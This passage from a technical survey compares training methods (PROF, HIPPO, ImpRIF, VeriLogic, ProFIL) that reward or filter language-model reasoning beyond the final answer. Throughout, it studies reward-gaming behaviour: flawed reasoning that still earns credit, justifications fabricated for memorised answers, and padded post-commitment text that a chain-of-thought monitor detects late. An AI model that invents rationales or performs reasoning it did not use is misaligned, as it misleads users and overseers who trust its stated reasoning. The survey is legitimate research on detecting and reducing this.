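A filter that discarded rollouts with unstable step scores averaged 27.1%, compared with 34.4% for PROGRS with the same four rollouts per prompt. This is a poor test of PROF, which samples extra rollouts so that discarding some doesn't shrink the update. In published results on five benchmarks, PROGRS scored 41.2% and PROF 39.6%, but the two methods used different training problems, and PROF was well ahead on Minerva Math (30.0% against 22.4%). With a 7B model, PROGRS had the best score on three of the six benchmarks, but an outcome-only baseline beat it on AMC 2023 by 66.0% to 57.0%.

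*FAPO* (2025) trains a language model to detect flawed-correct responses, and lowers their reward instead of removing them. With the default penalty, a flawed-correct response in effect earns 0, while a sound one earns 1 and a wrong one −1. When wrong responses outnumber sound ones, the group mean is below 0, so flawed-correct responses still have a positive advantage and the model can learn from them. Once sound responses outnumber wrong ones, the mean rises above 0 and flawed-correct responses become less likely. The penalty therefore discourages flawed reasoning only when the model has better examples to learn from, whereas PROF keeps the best of whatever correct rollouts there are.

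### Balance or better reasoning?

PROF favours correct rollouts with high step scores and also evens out the numbers of right and wrong answers. Either change could explain the gain in accuracy.

To separate the effect of balancing from that of ranking, Ye and colleagues tried a filter that balanced right and wrong answers but dropped rollouts at random within each group. It did only slightly better than GRPO, so balancing alone adds little. They also ranked rollouts by step score while keeping the original proportions of right and wrong answers. The 7B model then averaged 50.6, compared with 49.9 for GRPO and 51.7 for PROF-BOTH. Taken at face value, ranking adds 0.7 points by itself, and balancing adds another 1.1 when combined with ranking.

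These differences are small, and one of the figures is doubtful. Ranking without balance and PROF-POS have the same scores on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, they differ by exactly one point, with 65.2 for ranking without balance and 64.2 for PROF-POS, but the published PROF-POS average fits 65.2 better. One row may therefore be a copy of the other, in which case either the 7B result for PROF-POS or the result for ranking without balance is missing.

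Another experiment used RAFT++, the version of rejection sampling with clipping that Xiong and colleagues tested. RAFT++ trains only on correct rollouts, so there are no incorrect ones to balance. With eight rollouts per prompt, it averaged 37.75. When PROF kept at most four of the eight, the average rose to 39.29. This is the clearest evidence that the ranking itself has value, because the model learned more from fewer correct examples.

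Ranking correct and incorrect rollouts together worked worst of the variants compared. Incorrect rollouts often contain several valid steps, so their average scores can be high, and a joint ranking blurs the distinction the verifier has already made. Even after Ye and colleagues adjusted the scores for their overall level, the filter removed a disproportionate number of incorrect rollouts. Filtering only the incorrect group by step score also gave weaker results than PROF-POS or PROF-BOTH. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing good rollouts within the correct group.

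The PROF models also write more steps, so Ye and colleagues tested whether a filter based on the number of steps would do as well. That filter averaged 47.6, below plain GRPO, so the step scores evidently carry information beyond the number of steps.

### Evidence about the reasoning itself

In the audit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that found flaws in 26.28% of correct responses, PROF removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Random removal would have caught about 50%, because the filter was discarding the lower-scoring half of all correct responses. If it discarded exactly half, the share of flawed responses fell considerably, from 26.28% to about 18% by the auditor's standard. About 65% of the responses it discarded were sound.

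Ye and colleagues tested how useful the intermediate steps were after training, using problems that both the PROF model and the GRPO model had answered correctly. They sampled eight continuations from each step and counted how many reached the right answer. PROF had a higher average success rate on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% to 37.4%.

These gaps are much larger than the gaps in accuracy, but they don't directly measure whether the steps are valid. If each model continues its own solutions, a more capable model will succeed more often from the same point. The average also rises when a response reaches the result early and then checks or restates it in several steps, because success is almost certain from each of those later steps. This could favor PROF, whose responses contain more steps.

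The direct test is to audit correct answers after training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 6% of correct test answers from the PROF model and 8% of those from the GRPO model. Ye and colleagues report these rates without a margin of error. An audit would need roughly 1,250 answers from each model for a two-point gap to exceed the usual 95% margin. The two sets of correct answers also differ, because the PROF model solves some problems that the GRPO model doesn't.

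Judge error matters more at such low rates. If Claude wrongly flagged 5% of sound solutions, most of the flaws it reported in both models would be false alarms, and the real difference between the models could be proportionally larger or absent. Using an auditor other than the PRM from training helps, since a model trained to score well with one judge will not necessarily score well with another. But both judges are language models and may share biases, such as favoring solutions that spell everything out.

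PROF also takes more computation than GRPO. Ye and colleagues estimate that training on a rollout takes three times as much computation as generating it. If generating a rollout takes one unit, then on that estimate GRPO with four rollouts per prompt takes 4 + 12 = 16 units. PROF generates eight rollouts, scores all eight and trains on four, which takes about 8 + 8 + 12 = 28 units if the PRM is as large as the model in training, or 75% more per prompt.

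They therefore compared the two methods on the 7B model with 16 rollouts each, training GRPO on all 16 and PROF on eight. PROF gained more for the same estimated compute, especially on test problems that the untrained model never solved. But the estimate counts only arithmetic operations. Models generate text one token at a time, which is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved, so a method that samples more rollouts may take longer than the estimate implies.

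### Reasoning invented for a remembered answer

A PRM scores whether each step is right, which may not reveal where the answer came from. If a model saw a problem and its answer in earlier training, it can recall the answer and write a plausible justification, and the verifier will reward it. In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) trace this overlap with earlier training data in several popular reinforcement learning datasets, including NuminaMath, which Ye and colleagues used for PROF.

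Their method, HIPPO, deliberately produces this kind of reasoning and uses it for comparison:

1. The model writes rollouts in the usual way, with reasoning before the answer.
2. For the same prompt, the trainer fills in the correct answer first and has the model write eight explanations of it.
3. A small judge model compares each correct rollout from the first step with these eight explanations. It makes each comparison in both orders, and the trainer averages the results to cancel any preference for the first or second text.
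4. If the rollout wins more than half of the comparisons on average, it gets a bonus. Otherwise it gets none.

HIPPO adds the bonus to the reward, so it is not strictly a rollout filter. But it limits the judge's influence in similar ways, since only correct rollouts can earn the bonus, which is worth 0.25 compared with 1 for a correct answer. The all-or-nothing rule also seems to help. On a validation set of medical questions, the model scored 61.7% with this rule and 58.3% when the reward included the exact share of comparisons won.

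Lin and colleagues created the data overlap themselves. They took about 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 medical questions that the model usually got wrong, and fine-tuned the model mainly on the bare answers, with full solutions for only 20% of the data. Then they ran reinforcement learning on the same questions. This makes the cause of any memorisation clear, but it probably exaggerates the effect of a problem appearing somewhere in a huge training corpus.

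After this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 55.5% on mathematics and general reasoning with HIPPO and 54.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On medicine and biology, it averaged 55.4% with HIPPO and 53.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain in medicine and biology comes from the narrow genetics and molecular biology subsets of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the other four medical and biological tests, HIPPO is ahead by only about half a point.

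The alternatives did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on average. Scoring each rollout on its own lowered the medical average to 47.8%, and comparing ordinary rollouts with one another gave 49.9%. Lin and colleagues argue that the hinted explanations make the comparison easier because their flaws tend to occur together, so a judge needs to notice only one.

Small judges were tested against labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B labeled individual solutions as good or bad with only 53% to 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. When given hinted explanations for comparison, Qwen2.5-7B ranked a good solution above a bad one 73% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 68% of the time. Qwen3-4B scored 78% on both tests. Because the two tests measure different things, the exact benefit of the comparison is unknown, but it clearly makes the weaker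 judges more useful.

The judge may not be detecting rationalisation itself. A rollout that merely justifies a remembered answer should be about as good as the hinted explanations, so it would win about half of its comparisons and could earn the bonus by luck. The hinted explanations also follow a different template, so a rollout may win because it is written in the style of a derivation.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a child has whooping cough, and the question asks which medium would grow the bacterium. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model names the wrong species, gives it the toxin mechanism of the right one, and makes up a reason to choose the correct medium. The HIPPO model identifies *Bordetella pertussis* and reasons from there to the answer. Lin and colleagues call this derivation faithful, and it is far better than the first, but it also equates pertussis toxin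 with pertactin, a different protein.

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that the trained model had its answer before the reasoning. One measure compares how predictable a response is to the model when the reasoning comes first and when the answer comes first. A larger positive gap suggests that the answer follows from the reasoning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the gap fell from 14.84 to 0.93 on the overlapping mathematics data and from 13.72 to 4.28 on MATH-500, which served as the clean comparison. Data overlap can account for only part of the decline, unless MATH-500 was not clean either. They cite evidence that a related Qwen model can reproduce up to 54.6% of problems from MATH-500's parent collection word for word.

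HIPPO also takes a lot of compute. It generates eight hinted explanations per prompt in addition to eight ordinary rollouts. If all the rollouts are correct, comparing each of them with all eight explanations in both orders takes 128 judgements.

Neither method transfers directly to instructions with many constraints. HIPPO must give the model a known answer in advance, but a request for a two-sentence summary has many good answers. *Filtered Reasoning Score* notes that well-trained PRMs exist mainly for mathematics. Even a good PRM for instructions might miss shallow reasoning, because it detects wrong steps, and a paraphrase like the one in the bridge example has none.

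The judge in HIPPO uses broader criteria, including depth as well as correctness, so it might prefer the careful analysis. It could do so reliably only if it knew which checks the instruction required.

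## Can reasoning be checked against the structure of the constraints?

A judge can tell whether a chain of thought did the necessary checks if it has a list of them. Some training methods write that list as a graph, in which each node is a step and each link shows which step depends on which. For the instruction about the news report, the graph is small:

```
Is the text in French?
├─ yes → translate it → list three main points
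└─ no  → summarise it
          ├─ exactly two sentences
          ├─ fewer than 50 words
          └─ no "however"
```

The top node is a condition. Its value is "no" for the English report, so the three leaves on the lower branch are the active constraints. The careful chain of thought from the first section covers all these nodes, but the shallow one fails at the first node.

A graph can also improve scoring that considers only the answer. *LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) counts only the requirements on the active branch. Averaging over every requirement in the prompt would credit a correct summary with only three of five, because it contains no translation or list. After training, a 7B model scored 71.5 on IFEval with branch selection and 67.9 without it. However, the verifier does not check the reasoning.

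### Building instructions from graphs

In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw up the graph first and write the instruction from it, so they know the structure in advance. Their instructions also leave some steps unstated. For example, one requires the number of sentences to differ by at most one from the number of Jupiter's Galilean moons. The model has to recall that there are four Galilean moons, work out that it must write three to five sentences, and keep within that range. These steps correspond to the three types of node: knowledge, mathematical and conditional.

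The construction works as follows:

1. The researchers sample nodes from a stock of 168 factual questions, four arithmetic operations and 14 kinds of condition, such as "no more than" or "forbidden". The conditions apply to 21 features of a text that a program can check, such as its paragraphs, sentences or keywords.
2. A language model links the nodes into a graph and expresses it as a single constraint, leaving out the intermediate results.
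3. A language model writes a Python program that checks whether a response meets the constraint, and the researchers test the program on sample responses.
4. Other prompts screen out illogical constraints and select sets that don't conflict. One to five constraints, together with a user's question, make up an instruction.

The program checks the finished answer. To guide the reasoning, a language model describes the graph in words, covering each step only after the steps it depends on. A model then uses this description to write a full chain of thought, plan how to meet all the constraints together and check its draft. Yang and colleagues kept only examples that had full marks and correct answers, and used 8,748 of them for supervised fine-tuning.

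### What ImpRIF rewards

Reinforcement learning follows on another 11,167 instructions, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \max(0,\ R_{\text{task}} - R^{*}_{\text{task}}) + 0.2 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{logic}} + s_{\text{corr}}}{2}$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the share of constraints that the answer meets. (In conversations with several turns, a judge model checks some additional requirements.) $R^{*}_{\text{task}}$ is the share that a stronger model met on the same prompt, so the second term adds reward for exceeding that share. The last term rewards the reasoning, which GPT-5 scores from 0 to 1 for logic and for correctness.

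The paper describes GPT-5 as comparing the model's reasoning with the reference reasoning from the graph, but the judge prompt in its appendix mentions only the question and the model's reasoning. The prompt's marking scheme is generic, with 0.4 of the correctness score for detail and exploration, and 0.2 each for analysing the request, checking the result and avoiding obvious errors. A long chain that follows the French branch for an English text could score 0.8, while a brief chain that picks the right branch might score 0.2. If GPT-5 worked from this prompt alone, the reward doesn't test the reasoning against the constraint structure.

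Three people reviewed 100 of GPT-5's scores, and Yang and colleagues report 90% agreement. The reviewers judged whether each score was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than matching scores the reviewers had assigned independently.

### How much the graphs helped

The full training produced large gains on the researchers' own test set. The share of instructions with every constraint met rose from 17.70% to 49.11% for Qwen3-4B, from 19.87% to 51.85% for the 8B model, and from 21.40% to 57.62% for the 32B model. GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model, scored 62.19%. Gains on ComplexBench were smaller, at 3.9, 1.9 and 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues report average gains of 7.3, 9.3 and 9.9 points across five outside benchmarks.

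To find out whether graph-based reasoning was responsible, they fine-tuned the models on three versions of the same 7,777 examples. One version had ordinary reasoning, one followed fixed stages (restate, analyse, plan, verify), and one followed the graph. All three versions ended in correct answers. These are the shares of test instructions with every constraint met:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reasoning | Fixed stages | Graph-based |
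|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.70 | 35.47 | 34.96 | 35.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.87 | 35.38 | 35.51 | 38.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.40 | 41.82 | 40.52 | 41.93 |

Most of the improvement came from training on these instructions, whether or not the reasoning followed the graph. On the test where following the graph should matter most, it added 3 points for the 8B model and almost nothing for the other two. It helped more on other tests, such as MultiChallenge, which covers multi-turn conversations. The 32B model scored 54.11 there, compared with 46.43 with ordinary reasoning.

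The reward for reasoning also had little effect on the researchers' own test. Adding it to the reward for constraints changed the share of fully correct responses by −0.01, +0.64 and 0.00 points for the three models. These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that its gains are larger on logic-heavy tests, including this one. On ComplexBench the changes were +1.25, +0.35 and +0.11. The graphs seem to have helped mainly by producing hard instructions with answers that can be checked reliably.

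One published example suggests a reason. A reply must contain a number of bold words that is neither prime nor even, and it can have at most 103 characters. The model has to derive this limit from the 33 letters of the Cyrillic alphabet and the four symmetry axes of a square. The untrained Qwen3-8B derives the limit correctly but then settles on nine bold words, which don't fit, and retries until it stops trying. The trained model finds that one bold word also meets the requirement. The difficulty is in how the two constraints interact, but each graph covers only the steps within one constraint.

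### Proofs for true, false and unknown

Logic problems allow a stricter check, because a program can verify the reasoning itself. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems in which the model must decide from given premises whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It translates each problem into Lean 4, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

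The model must consider three paths before it answers. In the Positive Path, it argues that the premises support the statement and writes a Lean proof if it thinks they do. In the Negative Path, it does the same for the statement's negation. In the Unknown Path, it considers whether the premises support neither the statement nor its negation, and writes no proof. It also marks each path "supported" or "unsupported". In one example, the premises imply that Elian has good taste and can't have both good and bad taste. Asked whether he has bad taste, the model should prove the negation, mark only the Negative Path as supported, and answer "False".

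Two kinds of reward apply. A global reward covers the final answer and the format of the response. In addition, each path gets a local reward with up to three parts:

- The path part is 1 if the verdict matches the known solution.
- The verification part is 1 if Lean accepts the proof. The Unknown Path doesn't have this part.
- The consistency part is 1 if the verdict agrees with both the final answer and the outcome of the proof.

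Suppose the statement is true. The Positive Path could then score as follows:

| Verdict | Proof | Final answer | Path | Verification | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Accepted | True | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supported | Rejected | True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported | None | Unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A correct verdict with a failed proof therefore earns credit only for the verdict. With equal weights, it earns no more local reward than a path that wrongly gives up (last row), though the global reward is still higher for the right answer.

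The trainer normalises local rewards separately for each type of path and adds the resulting advantage only to the tokens of that path. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group correctly answer "True", but Lean accepts only four of the proofs. Every advantage would be zero under an outcome reward. With equal weights, VeriLogic adds +0.94 to the Positive Paths with accepted proofs and −0.94 to the others, so the model can still learn from the group.

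### Results against answer-only rewards

The baseline here is GRPO with the global reward alone. Average accuracy over six logic benchmarks was:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | VeriLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.00 | 92.70 | 96.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.70 | 81.03 | 90.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.50 | 61.06 | 67.39 |

The comparison overstates the effect of the training rewards, because VeriLogic also sends failed proofs back to the model at test time, with Lean's error messages, for up to three repairs. On Qwen3-8B, the local rewards alone raised accuracy from 92.70% to 93.67%, or roughly 16 more of the 1,700 test questions, and the repairs added the remaining 2.86 points. GRPO with random rewards reached 91.94%, so rewarding correct answers instead added only 0.76 points.

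Accuracy depends much more on where the local rewards are applied. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied each path's advantage to the whole response, accuracy was 90.76%, lower than without local rewards. Swapping the advantages of the Positive and Negative Paths reduced accuracy to 72.75%.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measures both accuracy and how often the reasoning behind a right answer was valid, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The model labels each step with a formal conclusion, the rule it used and the earlier steps or premises it relied on, and a prover checks each step. A right answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 otherwise.

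Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 769 problems. On the hard test set, the model trained on answers alone answered 91.31% of problems correctly, but only 21.97% of its responses combined a correct answer with sound reasoning. With the step check, these figures were 92.97% and 76.07%. A language model judged soundness and may have approved explicitly labelled steps more readily than free prose, but that is unlikely to explain all of the 54-point gap.

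These problems had only two possible answers, true or false, so a guess would often pass. If sound reasoning always leads to the right answer, the figures for the answer-only model imply that its flawed attempts passed about 89% of the time. An outcome reward then gives sound reasoning little advantage over flawed reasoning, as the argument about reliable shortcuts predicts.

A prover can still accept padding, because a restated premise is valid. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore credits a step only if it is valid, consistent with the reasoning so far, and not implied by earlier accepted steps. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, this method beat the best outcome-only baseline by up to 15.43 points. Of the checks described here, its check comes closest to a formal test for shallow reasoning.

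### What a structural check misses

All of these methods need the structure in advance. ImpRIF gets it by composing its own instructions from a small stock of parts. For a real user's request, a person or a model would have to write the graph, and any mistake in it would become a mistake in the reward. In VeriLogic, AI tools produced the Lean translations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that an accepted proof doesn't show that the translation is faithful to the original text. They kept only problems whose translation passed Lean's checks, and for true-or-false problems they also required an accepted proof. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems that are hard to formalise.

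Reasoning can also match the structure of the constraints without guiding the answer. VeriLogic checks verdicts and proofs but not every sentence of explanation around them. Experiments with small models show that correct answers do not always depend on valid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on school arithmetic and found that up to 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found correct answers with incorrect reasoning in 25.7% to 71.54% of cases, depending on the dataset, for models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. A model that can answer correctly after invalid steps may also write valid steps without using them.

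VeriLogic's own results contain a hint of this. When the models had to answer without reasoning, the VeriLogic version of Llama-3.1-8B was 6.58 points ahead of the GRPO version, slightly more than its lead with reasoning. Llama didn't need to write out the three paths to use what it had learned. The lead shrank to about one point for the two Qwen3 models.

Formal checks cannot verify style or meaning. *VerIF* (2025), a method for verifying instruction following, uses code only to check length, format and keywords, and leaves every other constraint to a judge model. In the running example, no program can check whether the two sentences summarise the report. The problem is worse when a condition depends on meaning, as in "if the customer sounds angry, apologise first". If the judge misreads the customer's tone, it activates the wrong branch, and the verifier scores the answer against the wrong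 constraints.

### Using the check as a filter

ImpRIF filters the examples for its supervised stage, and VeriLogic filters its problems, but neither filters rollouts during reinforcement learning. Both reward every rollout they sample.

The difference is large for shallow reasoning. In the earlier group of eight, three rollouts pass after a paraphrase, one passes after careful analysis and four fail. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and ImpRIF's judge adds 0.2 for the careful reasoning and 0.06 for each of the others, the careful rollout gets an advantage of +1.20, but each paraphrase still gets +0.93. If the trainer instead dropped passing rollouts whose reasoning never settled the condition, the paraphrases would have no influence on the update. The careful rollout would get +2.00 and each failure −0.50.

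In VeriLogic, filtering out correct answers with failed proofs would lose useful information. In the group where all eight answers are right and four proofs fail, the four remaining rollouts would have equal global rewards and so no advantage, whereas the local rewards distinguish the proofs that worked from those that failed. The filter would also need an exception for "Unknown", which has no proof to check. Otherwise, the trainer would discard every correct "Unknown" answer and never reinforce that response.

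## How can training remove reasoning that adds nothing?

A valid reasoning step can contribute nothing if the model could already have given the correct answer without it. Reasoning that a model writes after reaching this point is called post-commitment text. It takes time to generate, and an outcome reward gives it the same credit as the steps that led to the answer.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured something close to this. They had a language model find every candidate answer in the reasoning of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Depending on the model, 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens came after the first candidate. Over 90% of the reconsiderations kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. All this later text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The lazy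 reasoning that Xu and colleagues found in tool use is a different problem, since there the model goes in circles before it has a working answer.)

A model may also have its answer well before it writes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using probes. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probes could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the chain of thought, especially on easy questions that mainly test recall. Stopping the model once the probes could identify its answer reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on these questions and up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy.

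### Finding the commitment point

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use a probe to filter rollouts during training, a method they call probe-filtered reinforcement learning (ProFIL).

To create training labels for the probe, they take rollouts from the model before reinforcement learning and interrupt each one after every step. An added instruction tells the model to stop reasoning and answer, and the verifier checks the result. The commitment point is the first step after which this forced answer is correct:

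$$c(y;x) = \min\{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a^{*}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ steps of the reasoning, $F$ is the forced answer, and $a^{*}$ is the correct one. Every step after $c$ counts as post-commitment. For a chain of $T$ steps, the post-commitment share is

$$\frac{T-c}{\max(T-1,\,1)}$$

If no forced answer is correct, the share is zero by convention.

In one school mathematics problem, Polly has to stand as far as possible outside a dragon's reach and still hit it with a javelin. After the first step, the model's forced answer is 1,200 feet, the range of her throw. In the second step, the model subtracts the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and gets the correct answer, 200 feet. The third step restates that answer. The commitment point is therefore step 2, only step 3 is post-commitment, and the share is 1/2.

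Forcing an answer after every step of every rollout would slow down training, so Parekh and Goyal train the probe once to predict the labels from activations, then freeze it. On held-out rollouts, the probe scored a random post-commitment step above a random earlier step 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task.

### The filter

During reinforcement learning, the procedure for each prompt is:

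1. The current model writes eight rollouts, and the verifier scores the answers as usual.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text without writing anything, and the probe scores each step from this copy's activations.
3. The trainer averages each rollout's step scores. If the average $\bar p_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the rollout gets no reward and no advantage.

In symbols, a rollout with verifier reward $r_i$ gets

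$$\tilde r_i = \mathbf{1}[\bar p_i < \tau]\; r_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \mathbf{1}[\bar p_i < \tau]\;\frac{\tilde r_i - \mu(\tilde r)}{\sigma(\tilde r) + \epsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The trainer computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all eight rollouts, including those with zeroed rewards, so the filter also changes the advantages of the rollouts it keeps.

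Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the model in training can lower the probe's score only by writing different text. If the probe read the model being trained, training could also lower the score by changing the activations, leaving the text as padded as before. Each rollout needs an extra pass through the frozen copy, which takes about 60% as long as the update itself.

### What ProFIL changed

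Parekh and Goyal tested two models that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek R1. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K (school mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ToolUse (calls to outside functions) and MMLU-Redux (multiple-choice knowledge questions). The flagged share in this table is the fraction of rollouts with a probe score of at least 0.9, except on ToolUse, where it is the average fraction of planning blocks. The accuracy figures are for the final models with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token).

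| Task | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.267 | 0.076 | 0.214 | 0.183 |
| ToolUse | 0.527 | 0.468 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.624 | 0.624 |

Parekh and Goyal summarise these results as reductions of 11% to 100%. The 100% is for GSM8K, where the number of flagged rollouts fell from 3 in 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux, the number fell from 8 in 500 to 4. LiveCodeBench, where it fell from 35 in 131 to 10, is the only task on which the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap.

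The filter also had little to remove on GSM8K, where only 1.4% of the GRPO model's rollouts scored above the 0.5 threshold ProFIL used. Unless many more rollouts exceeded it early in training, the filter can hardly explain a five-point gain in accuracy. Each condition had only one training run, so the gain may be due to variation between runs.

For LiveCodeBench, the paper's main results table reports a different accuracy, 0.30 for GRPO and 0.37 for ProFIL. These are the highest values each model reached in repeated checks during training, with answers sampled at random. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate accuracy. In the final greedy test, the ProFIL model solved 24 problems and the GRPO model solved 28. This difference is too small to establish that ProFIL does worse, but the results don't support a claim that it improves programming. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge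 that the conclusion about accuracy depends on which measurement they use.

The flagged share comes from the same probe used in training, so it needs an independent check. The best evidence that the text itself changed comes from GPT-4.1, which judged 100 LiveCodeBench rollouts from each model without seeing the probe scores or the labels. It rated 49% of the GRPO rollouts and 73% of the ProFIL rollouts as faithful.

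A second judge compared pairs of rollouts and chose the one with more padding for its length. It chose the GRPO rollout in 71% of pairs on GSM8K and 72% on ToolUse, but in only 57% on LiveCodeBench. With one pair for each of the 131 problems, the 57% could be due to chance.

It is less clear that the probe detects post-commitment text specifically. By definition, such text exists only in rollouts from which a correct answer could be extracted. But only about 33% of the GRPO model's LiveCodeBench rollouts in the top third by probe score ended in a correct program. Either the model often had a correct program and then spoiled it, or the probe was also responding to something else, possibly style. Headings such as "Approach" and "Explanation", under which the model restarted a finished derivation, appeared in 72% of high-scoring rollouts, 3% of low-scoring ones, and none of the ProFIL model's.

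Parekh and Goyal report that accuracy was only 9% in the lowest-scoring third, and they interpret high scores as a show of confidence on problems the model has already solved. Part of the correlation between score and accuracy follows from the labels, which give a zero to every rollout that never reaches a correct answer. A failed rollout is therefore labeled as free of padding even if the model kept repeating the same search.

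### An extractable answer is not a valid argument

The commitment point shows when the model can give the right answer, not when it has justified that answer, a distinction Parekh and Goyal make themselves. ProFIL would therefore penalise a valid proof that ends with a long restatement and reward a short invalid proof that stops as soon as the answer is available.

A forced answer can also be a guess. On a question with four choices, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. If a guess after the first step is right, all the reasoning that follows counts as post-commitment, including the steps that justify the answer.

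This would be a serious problem for instructions with many constraints. The summary in the running example is easy to write, so suppose a verifier accepts the forced answer after the first step of both chains of thought. If the shallow paraphrase is one step long, its post-commitment share is 0. If the careful analysis takes five steps, its share is 4/4, or 1. The filter would then drop the careful rollout and keep the paraphrase.

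The outcome is better on prompts where the usual shortcut fails. If the attached text is in French and the model's forced answer is an English-style summary, the step that checks the language comes before the commitment point, so the filter keeps it. The filter can therefore preserve the analysis only on prompts that the model can't answer without it. Parekh and Goyal did not test open-ended instructions, which they list as future work.

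### When later checking is useful

ProFIL keeps corrections because a step that repairs a wrong answer comes before the commitment point. Parekh and Goyal conclude that the method therefore preserves self-correction by construction. This is true of the text in a single rollout, but the method may not preserve the habit of checking, because a model has to start a check before the check can show whether its answer is wrong.

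Suppose a model's first answer is right in 80 of 100 rollouts, and a thorough check would correct 5 of the 20 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 80% to 85%. In the 80 rollouts where the first answer was right, the check is post-commitment text. If the filter drops those 80 rollouts, only 5 of 100 rollouts with checks earn a reward, compared with 80 of 100 without checks. Training would then eliminate checking, even though it makes the model more accurate.

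The threshold reduces this effect. If the probe reproduces the labels exactly, one checking step at the end of a ten-step chain gives an average score of 0.1, which passes. Three checking steps give 0.3, which passes at the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails at the 0.2 that Parekh and Goyal used for LiveCodeBench. Final accuracy on that task was lower, as we would expect if useful checks had disappeared, but the difference is too small to show that they did.

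Some reconsideration reflects real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's favoured answer. A filter that removed these passages along with restatements would lose useful reasoning.

Text that does little to improve a rollout's own answer can still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues took correct rollouts in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each set, using 28 million tokens every time. Models trained on rollouts with six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on rollouts with one, even though the one-candidate set covered about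 twice as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the model learns other ways to solve the same problem from the later passages. The model was trained to imitate stronger models, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts. But it does show that a passage can teach the model something even when it doesn't change the answer to that problem.

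### Why a length penalty is a poor substitute

A simpler way to discourage padding is to penalise length. Parekh and Goyal tried this on LiveCodeBench by subtracting 0.025 from the reward for every 1,000 characters. The model's reasoning averaged 11,349 characters, compared with 11,875 under ProFIL and 12,382 under GRPO. But the flagged share was higher than under GRPO, at 0.374 (49 rollouts) compared with 0.267 (35 rollouts). The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference may be partly chance. The difference in flagged share between the length penalty and ProFIL is much too large to be explained by chance.

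A shorter response can contain proportionally more padding if the model cuts the wrong part. For example, if a ten-step chain commits to an answer at step 6, four of the nine steps after the first, or 44%, are post-commitment. If the model drops three exploratory steps and keeps the last four, the chain has seven steps and commits at step 3. The post-commitment share is then four of six, or 67%.

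GRPO's normalisation also magnifies small differences in length, as it does small differences in PRM scores. If all eight programs in a group fail, and four have 10,000 characters while the other four have 12,000, the shorter ones get an advantage of +1. Correct answers get the same advantage in a group where half the answers are correct.

Experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. The model earned a reward for a correct answer only if its response stayed within 4,000 tokens. When it trained on problems it solved at most half the time, its reasoning collapsed into very short responses, which sometimes left out double-checking. Training on easier problems shortened the reasoning without this damage and gave about the same accuracy on hard competition problems as training on the full set. Training on easy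 problems with a suitable token limit also raised the average accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2025 from 13.33% to 24.58% and cut its token use by 40%.

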